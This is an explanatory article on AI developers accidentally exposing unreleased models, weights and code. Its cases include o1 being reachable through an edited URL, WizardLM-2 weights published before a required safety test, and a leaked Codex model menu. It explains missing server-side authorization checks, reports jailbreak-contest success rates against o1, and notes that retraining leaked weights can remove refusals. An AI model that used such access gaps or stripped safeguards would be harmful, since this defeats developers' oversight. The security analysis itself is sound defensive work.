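# Accidental early exposure of unreleased AI models and source code by their developers

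## How AI releases work and what can be exposed by mistake

AI companies sometimes give outsiders access to a model, its code or internal drafts earlier than they intended. In September 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a preview of a model called o1 but held back the full version. For about two hours on a Friday at the start of November, users could send questions to what looked like the full version by changing one parameter in the web address, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s o1 model leaked on Friday and it is wild*. OpenAI told the site that it had been preparing limited outside access, "ran into an issue" and had since fixed it. The company did not confirm which model people had reached.

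An accidental exposure happens when a developer unintentionally makes something accessible to outsiders. A draft left on a public server counts even if no outsider opens it.

Theft differs from accidental exposure because someone defeats the developer's protections. In a deliberate leak, an insider with proper access knowingly passes the material on. In an announced test, outsiders use an unfinished model, but the developer has invited them and told them what they are getting. Headlines tend to call most of this "leaking", and the categories do overlap a little. The people who reached o1 had to edit an address, which is more than following a link, though no one reported that they defeated any check to do it. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published some of its own code by mistake in March 2026, a spokesperson called it "human error, not a security breach", as Nolan (2026)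 reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. That fits the definition of accidental exposure, though it is also the description a company would prefer.

### From training to the public

Training produces files containing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, usually in more than one version. Anthropic explains in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the safety document a developer publishes about a model) that it takes snapshots at various points in training, and that one version, "helpful only", has no safeguards. Only the staff who train, test and run the model should be able to open these files, and access is controlled on the storage itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model OpenAI launched that September, the company encrypts saved copies of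 the model and restricts access to them.

The company's own employees get access next. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls the use of a system inside the company that developed it "internal deployment". Employees give the model tasks, usually without handling the weights, and a staff login and a list of permitted users control access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently added a test before this step. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before opening an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass an evaluation, then limits access to a restricted group for a time before more staff can use them as coding agents.

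Outsiders usually can't tell how large these groups are. A model that a company calls "internal" may be available to forty people or four thousand. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are and whether access comes in tiers, and notes that no standard procedure for such reporting exists.

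Safety testing overlaps with internal use. Testers need access to the model, but the most important control here is that somebody can hold up the release and the people who publish must wait for that decision. This works only if nobody can publish without approval. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra from the public because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

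The developer then gives a few outsiders access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organizations, to test for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and then to a wider set of defenders. Even internal deployment may include outsiders under one definition cited in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which covers systems open to employees "and perhaps to a few external experts".

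Before outside testing begins, a company can keep a model on systems that outsiders have no reason to contact. Outside testers need access, often over the public internet and through the same product as everyone else, so the company has to admit a short list of accounts and block all others. OpenAI said the o1 exposure happened while it was preparing this kind of access.

In a staged rollout, the developer expands the list of permitted users in steps. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI first offered Astra to a limited set of organizations in a programme called Daybreak Access. OpenAI promised access "in the coming days" to paying ChatGPT customers and to developers who use the API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to a model. At each step, the server should check whether the account belongs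 to a group currently admitted. After general release, this check is mostly unnecessary because anyone who signs up, and pays if required, may use the model.

Not every model reaches general release. Anthropic decided against it for Mythos Preview, largely because of the model's hacking ability, and offered the model to partner organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Google withheld its Gemini 4 Argon from the public at first, as Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The list of permitted accounts for a restricted model may have to keep other users out for months, rather than just the last week before launch, and an error in it can expose a model that the developer never planned to offer the public in that form.

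### A hidden menu entry and an open server

Two easily confused mechanisms control much of the access in the later stages. A feature flag is a switch in a program that turns a function on for chosen users without a new release. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes the usual progression, in which a team ships unfinished code with the flag off, switches it on for employees, then perhaps for beta users or a random one per cent of customers, and finally for everyone. Server-side authorization is a check on the developer's own servers that a particular user may use a particular model.

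Suppose a company sells a chat service that runs on a model named fern-2. Its successor, fern-3, is finished, and 200 employees are trying it out. The chat page has a drop-down menu of models, and a flag correctly makes fern-3 appear there only for those 200 accounts.

Each time a user presses Enter, the page sends the server a small request that contains proof of login, the message and the name of the chosen model. A curious customer opens her browser's developer tools, copies the request, changes fern-2 to fern-3 and sends it again. On the server the code amounts to this:

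```
if account is not logged in: refuse
if model is not running: refuse
send the message to the model and return its answer
```

She has logged in and fern-3 is running, so she gets an answer from an unreleased model that the menu never offered her. What the server lacks is one more line before the last:

```
if model is not on this account's list: refuse
```

That line is the authorization. With it in place her edited request brings back an error, whatever the page displays.

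MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists this old and well-known fault as *CWE-602*, in which a server relies on the client (here, the chat page in the user's browser) to protect it. Users control the client, so they can change or remove its checks. The remedy in the entry is to repeat each of the client's security checks on the server, preferably in one central place, since a programmer who has to add a check to many separate routes may forget one. Hiding a model from the menu still has some use, because a request for fern-3 from an account whose menu doesn't include it is a fairly good sign that someone is probing. More broadly, OWASP, a foundation that works on software security, ranks broken access control as the most serious risk in its 2025 list. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one weakness of that type.

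A competent team might leave the line out partly because hiding only the entrance is normal practice. *Feature Flag*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends putting flags only on the entry points that lead users to a new feature, rather than on all the code behind them. Hodgson points out that much of an unreleased feature may then already be public, at an address users have no way to discover. He also warns that "curious or malicious end-users" can try a method many testers like, which is to switch a flag for a single request through a cookie or a parameter in the web address. That risk may be tolerable for a half-built button on a shopping site, but it looks much worse when the button leads to a model the company has decided most people shouldn't have.

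A flag can control access safely, depending on where the decision happens and whether the user can alter it. If the server looks up the flag for the user's account and refuses the request when the flag is off, this check serves as authorization.

### What an outsider gets, and what the developer can take back

The fern-3 customer has query access, so she can send prompts and read answers while the model stays on the company's servers. That is enough to learn a good deal about what a model can do. During the two hours that o1 was accessible, one user had the model work through an image puzzle for nearly two minutes, and another had it describe a picture of a SpaceX launch in detail. The developer can end query access by closing the route, but it can't take back answers that people have already saved. This hardly matters for a description of a rocket, but it could for Mythos Preview, which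 Anthropic found can discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. An hour of access might be enough to get a working attack, which would still work after the company had closed the route.

Exposed documents and model names can reveal a developer's plans, but they don't contain a usable model. Nolan used an Anthropic draft that Fortune obtained in March 2026 to report that a coming tier of model would be larger, more capable and more expensive than Opus, then the company's top line. A developer can take such a page down in minutes, but the plans are no longer secret once someone has read and reported them. Names are usually the most harmless of these items, but they can help someone reach a model, as with the fern-3 customer, who needed only a login and the right name.

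Source code for a harness falls somewhere in between. A harness is software that gives a model tools, instructions and permissions, as Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code does for Claude. Anyone with the code can study how the product gets its results, and a competitor can copy the methods. After the Claude Code exposure, Roy Paz, a security researcher at LayerX Security, told Fortune he was more worried about non-public details of Anthropic's internal systems, which might help a capable attacker look for ways around safeguards. The code doesn't contain the model, so a copied harness still has to send its requests to a server that runs Claude, which still requires authorization.

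A company that releases code by mistake can withdraw the package, as Anthropic did after a similar mistake with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025, but everyone who downloaded it keeps a copy. The company can replace any exposed passwords or access keys, and the old code becomes a less accurate guide to the product with each new version, but the ideas in it remain known.

Weights are the worst of these to expose, because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer. OpenAI describes Astra's protection against cyber misuse as a series of layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers meant to detect abuse while the system runs, and later detection of abusive accounts. Only the refusals are in the weights. The other layers run on OpenAI's servers and would not protect a private copy, whose holder could also retrain it until the refusals weakened or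 disappeared. The largest models need a lot of expensive hardware, but this is much more of an obstacle for hobbyists than for companies or states.

A developer cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them. It can delete its own upload and ask other sites to delete theirs, which slows new downloads but leaves copies on private disks. Some developers publish weights on purpose, and for them a single upload replaces nearly the whole sequence of testers, lists and staged access. They have to run any safety tests before the upload, because afterwards they cannot limit who has the file.

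## WizardLM-2: weights published before a required safety test

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published the weights of two new language models, then withdrew them within hours because it had skipped a safety test the company required. The team, which called itself WizardLM, worked in Beijing as part of Microsoft Research Asia and had always meant to give the weights away.

WizardLM announced three models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model files. They were named 7B, 70B and 8x22B after their approximate size in billions of weights. The team said the largest was the best open model in its internal evaluation and came very close to a recent GPT-4 version when people compared their answers. The team released the 8x22B and 7B weights immediately under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, alter and pass on the files, and promised the 70B model in the following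 days.

The team posted its launch announcement on X at 15:47 UTC on Monday 15 April, a time calculated from the post's number, which encodes when it was posted. OctoAI, a company that hosted models for business customers, also dated the announcement to Monday. The technology news site The Information, which broke the story, dated it to Tuesday, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The two dates hardly conflict, because the post went up thirteen minutes before Tuesday in Beijing.

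The files disappeared some hours later. A Hugging Face user noticed within about 20 minutes and asked whether the team would bring them back. teiss reported that links to the models on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site for sharing code, now led to error pages. The team's blog post also disappeared. WizardLM apologised to the user and explained that it hadn't released a model for months and was "unfamiliar with the new release process". It had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which all new models now had to complete. It said it was running the test quickly and would re-release the model as soon as possible. WizardLM posted the same explanation on X on 16 April, and Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces the post. The exact length of the exposure and the identity of the person who spotted the omission are not public.

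This seems to count as an accidental exposure, even though the researchers meant to publish that day. Judging by its own rules, Microsoft did not mean to publish an untested model, and the company's intention seems the better guide because the release was its decision to make.

### A rule the team had to remember

The Information, citing an employee familiar with the process, reported that every AI model needed approval from Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board before publication. The board tested whether a model could carry out harmful tasks, such as producing violent or disturbing content. Slashdot's excerpt of the report does not name the employee.

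Microsoft (2023) described a board of the same name differently in a statement of its safety policies for that year's UK AI Safety Summit. Microsoft ran this board jointly with OpenAI and had set up its procedures in 2021. A frontier model (one among the most capable in existence) went to the board before release if it reached capability thresholds the two companies had agreed on. Microsoft then separately reviewed the model inside the finished product. It isn't obvious that a small team's retrained version of somebody else's open model would reach such a threshold.

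Microsoft may have expanded the board's responsibilities over the winter, which would fit the team's remark about a new process, or the employee may have been describing a second, purely internal board. The team's apology doesn't settle this because it mentions the test but not a board.

Either way, the rule worked only if the people publishing knew about it and remembered it. For example, a researcher who had spent six months on other work could still have write access to the company's Hugging Face page. If the company had added a test to its policy in that time, the upload process would look the same to him, and he could make the files public without knowing the test was required.

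Now suppose that only a central release service can write to that page, and that it first checks for an approval attached to those exact files. The same researcher, still unaware of the test, gets an error message, asks a colleague what it means, and learns about the test. He loses an afternoon. The policy is the same in both cases, but under the first arrangement, the people most likely to break it are those who have been away longest, and they get no warning until someone else notices.

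A system that refuses unapproved uploads covers only the routes the company controls, so a researcher with a copy of the files and a personal account can still bypass it. It also doesn't help much if senior people decide to go ahead anyway. Madhyamam, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from the joint safety board, although OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft first denied that the tests used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the investigation appeared. This account is second-hand and describes a decision rather than forgetting a step, but as with WizardLM-2, a model reached the public without the board's approval.

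Other Microsoft teams did follow the process. In the same month as the WizardLM-2 upload, the company released Phi-3, a family of small models whose weights it also publishes. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the Phi team went through several rounds of measuring harmful output, having specialists attack the models, and retraining them, until harmful content had fallen by 75% on average.

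Later in 2024 Microsoft launched an internal tool that puts its responsible-AI requirements into one workflow, which it says is meant to cut "unnecessary toil". In mid-September it added a dashboard that tracks whether teams have completed those requirements. Teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance that year. Such a tool would have made it much harder for the WizardLM researchers to be unaware of the test. But a dashboard that records a missing step is weaker than a system that blocks the upload, because someone has to check the dashboard in time. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes centrally managed oversight before release, with nearly 2,500 generative AI releases assessed in the year to June 2026, too many to track reliably from memory.

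### What happened to the copies

Several people downloaded WizardLM-2 in the hours before Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face, and then uploaded it to both sites again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Memetica spotted the copies first. 404 Media judged that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet", and Microsoft declined to comment. Android Authority found that a link in the team's Discord chat channel apparently led to a list of more copies.

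OctoAI also continued to host the 8x22B model commercially, having rushed to launch it just before Microsoft withdrew the original. It offered the model as an experimental service named "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI said the withdrawal increased demand because Reddit users wanted the model they assumed was toxic.

Meta had already found that a developer can do little once copies of its model are circulating. In February 2023 it offered the first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later the weights were on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Although this was a leak by someone else rather than a publishing mistake by the developer, the aftermath was similar. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users quickly hosted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. One user got the 65-billion-parameter version running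 on a single data-centre chip, another ran a smaller version on a MacBook, and a third turned the model into a chatbot that people prompted to produce hate speech. Microsoft had released its weights under a licence that allows redistribution, so it probably had even less basis for takedown requests than Meta.

The team does not seem to have re-released the model as promised. About ten months later, WizardLM's Hugging Face page had no announcement of a re-release and no toxicity test result. The team was still active in July 2024, when it announced a paper on its training method in a post that also discusses WizardLM-2. So the official version was available for a few hours, and anyone who has used the model since then has used someone's copy of it.

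### Was the model toxic?

OctoAI asked Vijil, a company that tests AI systems, to find out, and published the results in the same week as the withdrawal. Vijil gave 9,900 prompts in nine categories to WizardLM-2 8x22B and to two models from Mistral AI, a French company. One was Mixtral 8x22B, the open model that the Microsoft team had trained further to make WizardLM-2. The other was Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older, popular model that Mistral had trained to follow instructions. The prompts came from a public collection called RealToxicityPrompts, a model built to generate attacks, and human experts, and Vijil picked the most provocative in each category. A separate model then judged whether each answer was toxic. The figures are the percentage of prompts each model passed.

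| Category | WizardLM-2 8x22B | Mixtral 8x22B (base) | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 96.5 | 75.6 | 95.4 | 1,000 |
| Profanity | 96.4 | 79.6 | 96.4 | 1,000 |
| Severe toxicity | 97.4 | 79.8 | 96.8 | 1,000 |
| Identity attacks | 100 | 86.8 | 99.0 | 1,000 |
| Flirtation | 99.4 | 93.0 | 99.3 | 1,000 |
| Sexually explicit | 99.3 | 93.7 | 99.5 | 1,000 |
| Threat | 100 | 96.6 | 100 | 1,000 |
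| Adversarial attacks | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Continuation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2,850 |
| Aggregate as published | 98.33 | 89.46 | 92.93 | 9,900 |
| Plain average of the nine rows | 98.33 | 89.46 | 98.49 | 9,900 |

OctoAI's headline result was that WizardLM-2 scored 98.33, well ahead of both Mistral models, but one of those comparisons looks wrong. The published aggregate for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct is 92.93, but it scored at least 95.4 in every category, so no average of those scores could be that low. For the other two models, the aggregate is the average of the nine category scores. The same calculation for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct gives 98.49, slightly above WizardLM-2.

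WizardLM-2 did score much better than the base model. On insults, for example, it failed about one prompt in thirty, while the base model failed roughly one in four. This is to be expected, because a base model mostly continues whatever text it receives, while training for conversation tends to make answers more polite. WizardLM-2 did worse than both other models only on adversarial attacks, but its score of 96% on 50 prompts means two failures, which is too few to conclude much from.

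The result is clear enough to say that people who downloaded WizardLM-2 8x22B probably got a less offensive model than the one Mistral had deliberately put online the week before. But the comparison can't stand in for the test Microsoft missed, because Microsoft's prompts and pass mark aren't public. OctoAI also had an interest in a good score, since it was offering the model to its customers, and Vijil didn't test the 7B model.

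The direct harm was therefore slight. Toxicity testing checks for insults, threats, sexual content and similar output, and isn't designed to test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A retrained version of a public model probably added little to those capabilities anyway. The procedural failure is more worrying, because the same missed step would have put a dangerous model online just as easily, and deleting it a few hours later would have achieved just as little.

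### Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss

Three months later, what appeared to be the weights of Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, were online about a day before their official release on 23 July (Meta, 2024). GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter from that day, describes an alleged leak the day before, in which a copy of nearly 820 gigabytes appeared on Hugging Face and people could download it through 4chan. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* gives 763.84 gigabytes. The two figures agree if the second is in the binary units that many programs use. The size is also about right for the model, since 405 billion weights at two bytes each come to 810 gigabytes. This doesn't prove that the files were genuine, but faking them would have taken some effort.

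The cause is much less certain. NewBeeNLP says the owner of a Hugging Face repository apparently failed to make it private in time. Longport traces the leak to a GitHub page belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, but may have confused it with a separate leak of the model's early test scores, which Dataconomy's *Leaked* (2024) reported. Neither explanation has first-hand support, so it remains unclear whether Meta or a partner released the model by accident or someone leaked it deliberately.

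Whatever its cause, the leak mattered less than the WizardLM-2 upload in that Meta was about to publish the same model, so early downloaders gained only about a day. Few could have done much in that time, since a model that large doesn't fit on ordinary hardware. They also avoided giving Meta the contact details it requests before a download.

The closest later parallel involved OpenAI, which was preparing its first open-weight language models in six years. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* describes screenshots of Hugging Face repositories with names such as "yofo-deepcurrent/gpt-oss-120b". The repositories had already been deleted, but the accounts that held them reportedly included OpenAI staff. *OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face*, a Hacker News thread started by skadamat, links to an X post about the discovery, and the post's ID number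 dates it to 1 August 2025. Commenters on the thread disagreed about whether the leak was a mistake or deliberate publicity.

Four days later OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The repositories were probably real, since their names matched. A configuration file, which describes how a model is built but doesn't contain the model itself, did leak. There is no good evidence that anyone obtained the weights, and OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed the episode. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* reported that the company had delayed the release several times for more safety testing. If the repositories contained the weights, they were uploaded near the end of that testing, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI had finished it by 1 August.

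## OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.5: models reachable before launch

Outsiders reached OpenAI's o1 before launch in November 2024 and, apparently, its GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Both models stayed on the company's servers, so OpenAI could end the access quickly, whereas Microsoft couldn't recover WizardLM-2 because people had downloaded the weights. OpenAI acknowledged the o1 error in two sentences. It does not appear to have explained the GPT-5.5 exposure, which some users suspect was a publicity stunt.

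### Two hours with o1

The o1 models reason through a problem before they answer. Paying ChatGPT customers already had o1-preview and the smaller, faster o1-mini, but OpenAI had not announced a release date for the full o1. The Decoder reported that on Friday 1 November, several users found they could open it by adding "?model=o1" to the end of ChatGPT's web address. According to TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT users find hidden o1 model featuring image input*, they read the raw responses that ChatGPT's servers send to the browser, then changed the "slug", the short identifier the page uses to request a model. Anyone who had used o1-preview could have guessed the slug for the full model.

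People first reached the model by editing a web address, but soon anyone could click a ready-made link. TechRadar's *ChatGPT o1 model briefly escapes preview mode* (2024) reproduces two posts from X dated 2 November, probably because Friday evening in America was already Saturday elsewhere. One includes the link, credits a user called Jaicraft39 with the discovery, and tells readers to "Expect this to be plugged quickly". Tom's Guide reported that the exposure lasted about two hours, while TechRadar said "a few hours". Neither gives a start or end time.

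People mostly used the time to show off what the model could do. Besides the image puzzle and the rocket launch, users gave it a complex maths problem, according to Tangermann in *OpenAI Accidentally Leaked Its Upcoming o1 Model*. A Reddit user gave it a file of structured data that had been too long for o1-preview. Someone else uploaded a screenshot of a text conversation, and the model analysed it and reproduced the emojis. Users reported that it could handle about 200,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, compared with the 32,000 that TestingCatalog gives for ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscribers. None of these reports mentions anyone trying to get dangerous output, though anyone who tried had little reason to post about it.

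OpenAI never confirmed which model had answered. According to one post on X, the label on the page just read "ChatGPT", so it didn't identify the model. Getting an answer doesn't prove much either, because a server that receives an unfamiliar model name may use its default model without notice.

The model's behaviour is better evidence. It accepted images and spent nearly two minutes thinking about one of them. Neither o1-preview nor o1-mini could take images, as OpenAI's safety documentation later confirmed. GPT-4o, the standard model at the time, could take them but wasn't built to reason at length before answering. No public ChatGPT model did both, so the users had almost certainly reached some version of o1. It is harder to tell which version, because OpenAI was testing several that autumn.

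### The likely fault

Since the parameter in the address only requests a model, the server must have accepted accounts that it should have refused, a failure of server-side authorization. That much is a fairly safe inference. The reason for the failure isn't public, and at least three different mistakes would have looked the same to users:

- The server had no check on individual accounts for o1, and the menu was the only barrier.
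- The server had a check, but the list was wrong, with "all paying customers", say, where a few named testers should have been.
- Someone switched the model on before the list took effect.

OpenAI's explanation that it was "preparing limited external access" fits a wrong access list or steps done in the wrong order slightly better than a missing check, because people make both of those mistakes while setting up a small group of users. But the explanation doesn't rule out a missing check, which could go unnoticed until a company first puts an unreleased model on its public servers.

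How much the repair protected depends on the cause of the exposure. Correcting one list would have protected only one model, but if the check was missing altogether, the next unreleased model would have been exposed in the same way until someone added the check. OpenAI told both Tom's Guide and Futurism, Tangermann's publication, "This has now been fixed", which could describe either repair.

It is also unclear who was supposed to get the limited access. OpenAI already had outside experts testing o1 that month, but they used either the API or a separate interface for sampling the model's answers. The exposure happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI may have been setting up another group of testers there or moving the existing ones over.

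OpenAI has not disclosed how many accounts reached the model, how many prompts they sent, or whether free accounts could also reach it. It has not said which version was running, which safeguards were active, or whether staff reviewed the conversations afterwards. It is also not known whether the company's monitoring caught the problem or an employee saw the posts on X.

### What OpenAI had tested by then

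OpenAI (2024) had published *OpenAI o1 System Card* on 12 September, before the exposure. Despite its title, the card reports safety test results for o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI (2024) published the full model's card under the same title on 5 December, almost five weeks after the exposure.

| | Card of 12 September | Card of 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | o1-preview and o1-mini | o1 |
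| Testing by outside experts | Early August to mid-September | October to early December |
| Overall risk rating | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Medium | Medium |
| Cybersecurity; model autonomy | Low | Low |
| Safety results for image input | None | Yes |

Both cards state the same rule from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below after mitigation, meaning after the safety training and other protections intended for launch. It could continue developing a model that scored "high".

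On 1 November, the public had ratings for two smaller related models but not for o1 itself. Outside testing had begun no more than a month earlier and would continue for about another month. OpenAI evaluated its models throughout development and again just before launch, so it may have had a provisional internal rating for o1 by then, but it hasn't published the date of any such rating.

The December rating suggests the exposed model was within the limit. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results, rated o1 "medium" even before mitigation, and gave the mitigated version the same rating "to err on the side of caution". So even if users had reached a version without the full safety training, it would probably have passed. This assumes the model running on 1 November was no more capable than the ones OpenAI rated, which seems likely for an earlier snapshot. The rating also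 doesn't cover everyday harms such as abusive content, which are outside the four risk categories.

Image input was the largest gap in the published testing. Many of the users tried images first, but the September card didn't cover them because neither of its models accepted images. On 1 November, nobody outside the company and its testers had any figures on how safely o1 handled them. The December card reported that o1 avoided unsafe output on 96% of disallowed requests that combined text and images, compared with 99% for GPT-4o, which isn't an alarming difference. It also wrongly refused far fewer harmless requests of that kind, about 4% compared with about half for GPT-4o.

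OpenAI also let people attack o1 in the Gray Swan Arena, which hosts contests in "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse. About 6% of attempts to get harmful text from o1 succeeded, compared with roughly 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the difference to o1 giving longer and more detailed answers once someone got past its refusals. Attempts to get malicious code succeeded less often with o1 (5%) than with GPT-4o (6%).

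An attacker would have gained little from two hours with the model. In OpenAI's tests on hacking competition problems, o1 solved 13% of the professional-level challenges, while o1-preview, which paying customers could already use, solved 16%. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, tested a pre-release version of o1 on 40 competition challenges, with ten attempts at each. It solved 45%, and the best public model they compared it with solved 35%. On a British set of tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, o1 tied with the best public model at 46%.

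According to the institutes' report, the version of o1 they tested before launch did not yet have all the protections planned for the release and had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes don't give test dates, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT was running a similar version on 1 November. OpenAI's outside experts also tested snapshots "at different stages of training and safety mitigation maturity". Some of those were evidently less protected than the version customers got in December, and the exposed model could have been any of them. A launch candidate seems more likely to me than an early research version, but only because OpenAI was preparing to show the model to outsiders.

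The December card was an imperfect guide to the model OpenAI released. The blogger thezvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card largely described tests of other versions, and said OpenAI had not substantively answered his questions. The card partly supports his complaint. OpenAI ran its catastrophic-risk evaluations on a "near-final" version and judged that the results still applied after some later improvements to instruction following. For one test of deceptive answers, the card reports a rate for o1 but says the test used text from o1-preview. Matching test results to the right version would be even harder for an unidentified snapshot that was online for two hours than it was for this planned launch.

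### The Codex menu

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI's internal model menu appeared for some users with Pro accounts in Codex, the company's programming tool, according to the technology blog PiunikaWeb (2026). The menu listed GPT-5.5, oai-2.1, arcanine and several versions of glacier-alpha. It soon disappeared, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 the next day.

Some users said they got answers from GPT-5.5, though a model's name can appear in a menu without the server answering requests for it. One developer claimed that it took three minutes to fix a problem that had held them up for four hours. Another had it design and code a web page before the access ended, and others found that it was faster and used fewer tokens. PiunikaWeb doesn't describe any working prompts for oai-2.1, arcanine or glacier-alpha, so the blog's only evidence for those models is their names.

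*OpenAI revela GPT-5.5 tras errores, pistas en X y un frenesí*, in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior, adds that Reddit users shared videos of the menu, including pop-up descriptions that presented GPT-5.5 as a model for advanced programming. It also says, without citing a source, that a separate configuration error that day let users talk to arcanine. Windows Report's *GPT-5.5 Release Date Looks Set for Today* repeats the menu story and credits PiunikaWeb, so it isn't independent confirmation.

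The evidence for GPT-5.5 is much thinner than for o1. OpenAI admitted a fault with o1, and the model did something that no public model could do. The claims about GPT-5.5 rest on users' impressions that it was quick and good at design, and people easily form such impressions of any model with an exciting name. The launch a day later doesn't prove much either, because by 22 April people were already expecting a GPT-5.5 release that Thursday, and a hoaxer could have picked the right name. A hoax was less likely with the gpt-oss repositories because they had unusual names that OpenAI then used. The videos and the number of separate users still make a real menu the best explanation. It is plausible that the answers came from GPT-5.5, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown that they did.

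If the reports are right, the failure differed from the one in November 2024, when ChatGPT's menu correctly left out o1 but users requested it anyway. In Codex, the menu showed models it should have hidden, and the server then answered requests for at least one of them. A single mistake could cause both problems. Suppose the server keeps one list of models for each group of accounts, and uses it both to fill the menu and to approve requests. Putting some Pro customers in the employees' group by mistake would then show them the internal menu and let them use everything on it. The usual advice to repeat each check on the server wouldn't help, because the server would be checking against the wrong list.

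This exposure was less worrying than the o1 one because it came so close to launch. At the launch, OpenAI said it had evaluated GPT-5.5 across its "full suite of safety and preparedness frameworks" and worked with internal and external testers. It is unlikely to have done all that overnight, so most of the testing was presumably complete when the menu appeared. Pro customers were also among the first to get the model officially, so those who got it early gained about a day. This reassurance doesn't extend to the other entries on the menu, because neither their purpose nor the state of their testing was public.

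### Names without models

Smaller slips have revealed models' names without letting anyone use the models. The name GPT-5.4 reportedly appeared in an error message in March 2026, and the name GPT-6 Astra reportedly appeared in a Codex feature flag that September. OpenAI released each model in the same month its name appeared.

A leaked name is a sign that a launch may be near, and some people bet on it. On the prediction market Polymarket, the probability of a GPT-5.5 release reached 86% on 23 April, according to Excélsior. OpenAI had also been dropping hints by then, so the name's appearance in the menu can't fully explain that figure. Where people can bet on release dates, whoever sees a leaked name first has information worth money, and so does an employee who knows that the name is about to appear.

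### Accident or advertisement?

Many users didn't believe that the Codex menu was an accident. KOCPC (2026), a Taiwanese technology site, quotes a Reddit comment: "The ‘accidental’ framing really does a lot of heavy lifting." People had expressed similar doubts about the gpt-oss repositories the year before.

They had some reason to be suspicious. On the day the menu appeared, OpenAI posted "NS41" on X without explanation. This is "5.5" in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. Meanwhile, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was urging programmers angry with Anthropic for removing Claude Code from some customers' Pro plans to "come to the light side". When one replied that he would subscribe if GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 came out on Thursday, Altman answered with a saluting emoji. A glimpse of the new model in OpenAI's rival programming tool would have helped him win those customers.

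The timing is weaker evidence of a deliberate leak than it seems. Shortly before a launch, engineers put the new model on the public servers, add it to menus and change who may use it, so accidents should cluster then too. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 only seven weeks after GPT-5.4, so most of the weeks in between were close to a launch. Altman's jokes are consistent with either explanation, because a company that had accidentally leaked its model a day before launch would also have good reason to make the best of it.

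The "NS41" post arguably counts against a staged leak, because it got people talking about GPT-5.5 without giving anyone access to a model or revealing anything else. The menu also displayed oai-2.1, arcanine and glacier-alpha, which a marketing department had no obvious reason to show competitors the day before launching something else. Someone may have thought the extra names would make the leak more convincing, but a misplaced group of accounts is a simpler explanation.

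The publicity theory is even weaker for o1. The launch was almost five weeks away, outside experts were still testing the model, and OpenAI told two publications that it had made a mistake. OpenAI had also been discussing o1 publicly since September and could have demonstrated it at any time.

OpenAI's internal records could settle whether the exposure was an accident or a stunt. The log of configuration changes would show who opened the menu to Pro accounts, whether anyone had approved it, and whether the change had an end time from the start. An urgent ticket and a hurried reversal would point to an accident, while messages between marketing staff and engineers beforehand would point to a stunt. A former employee's account would help if documents supported it.

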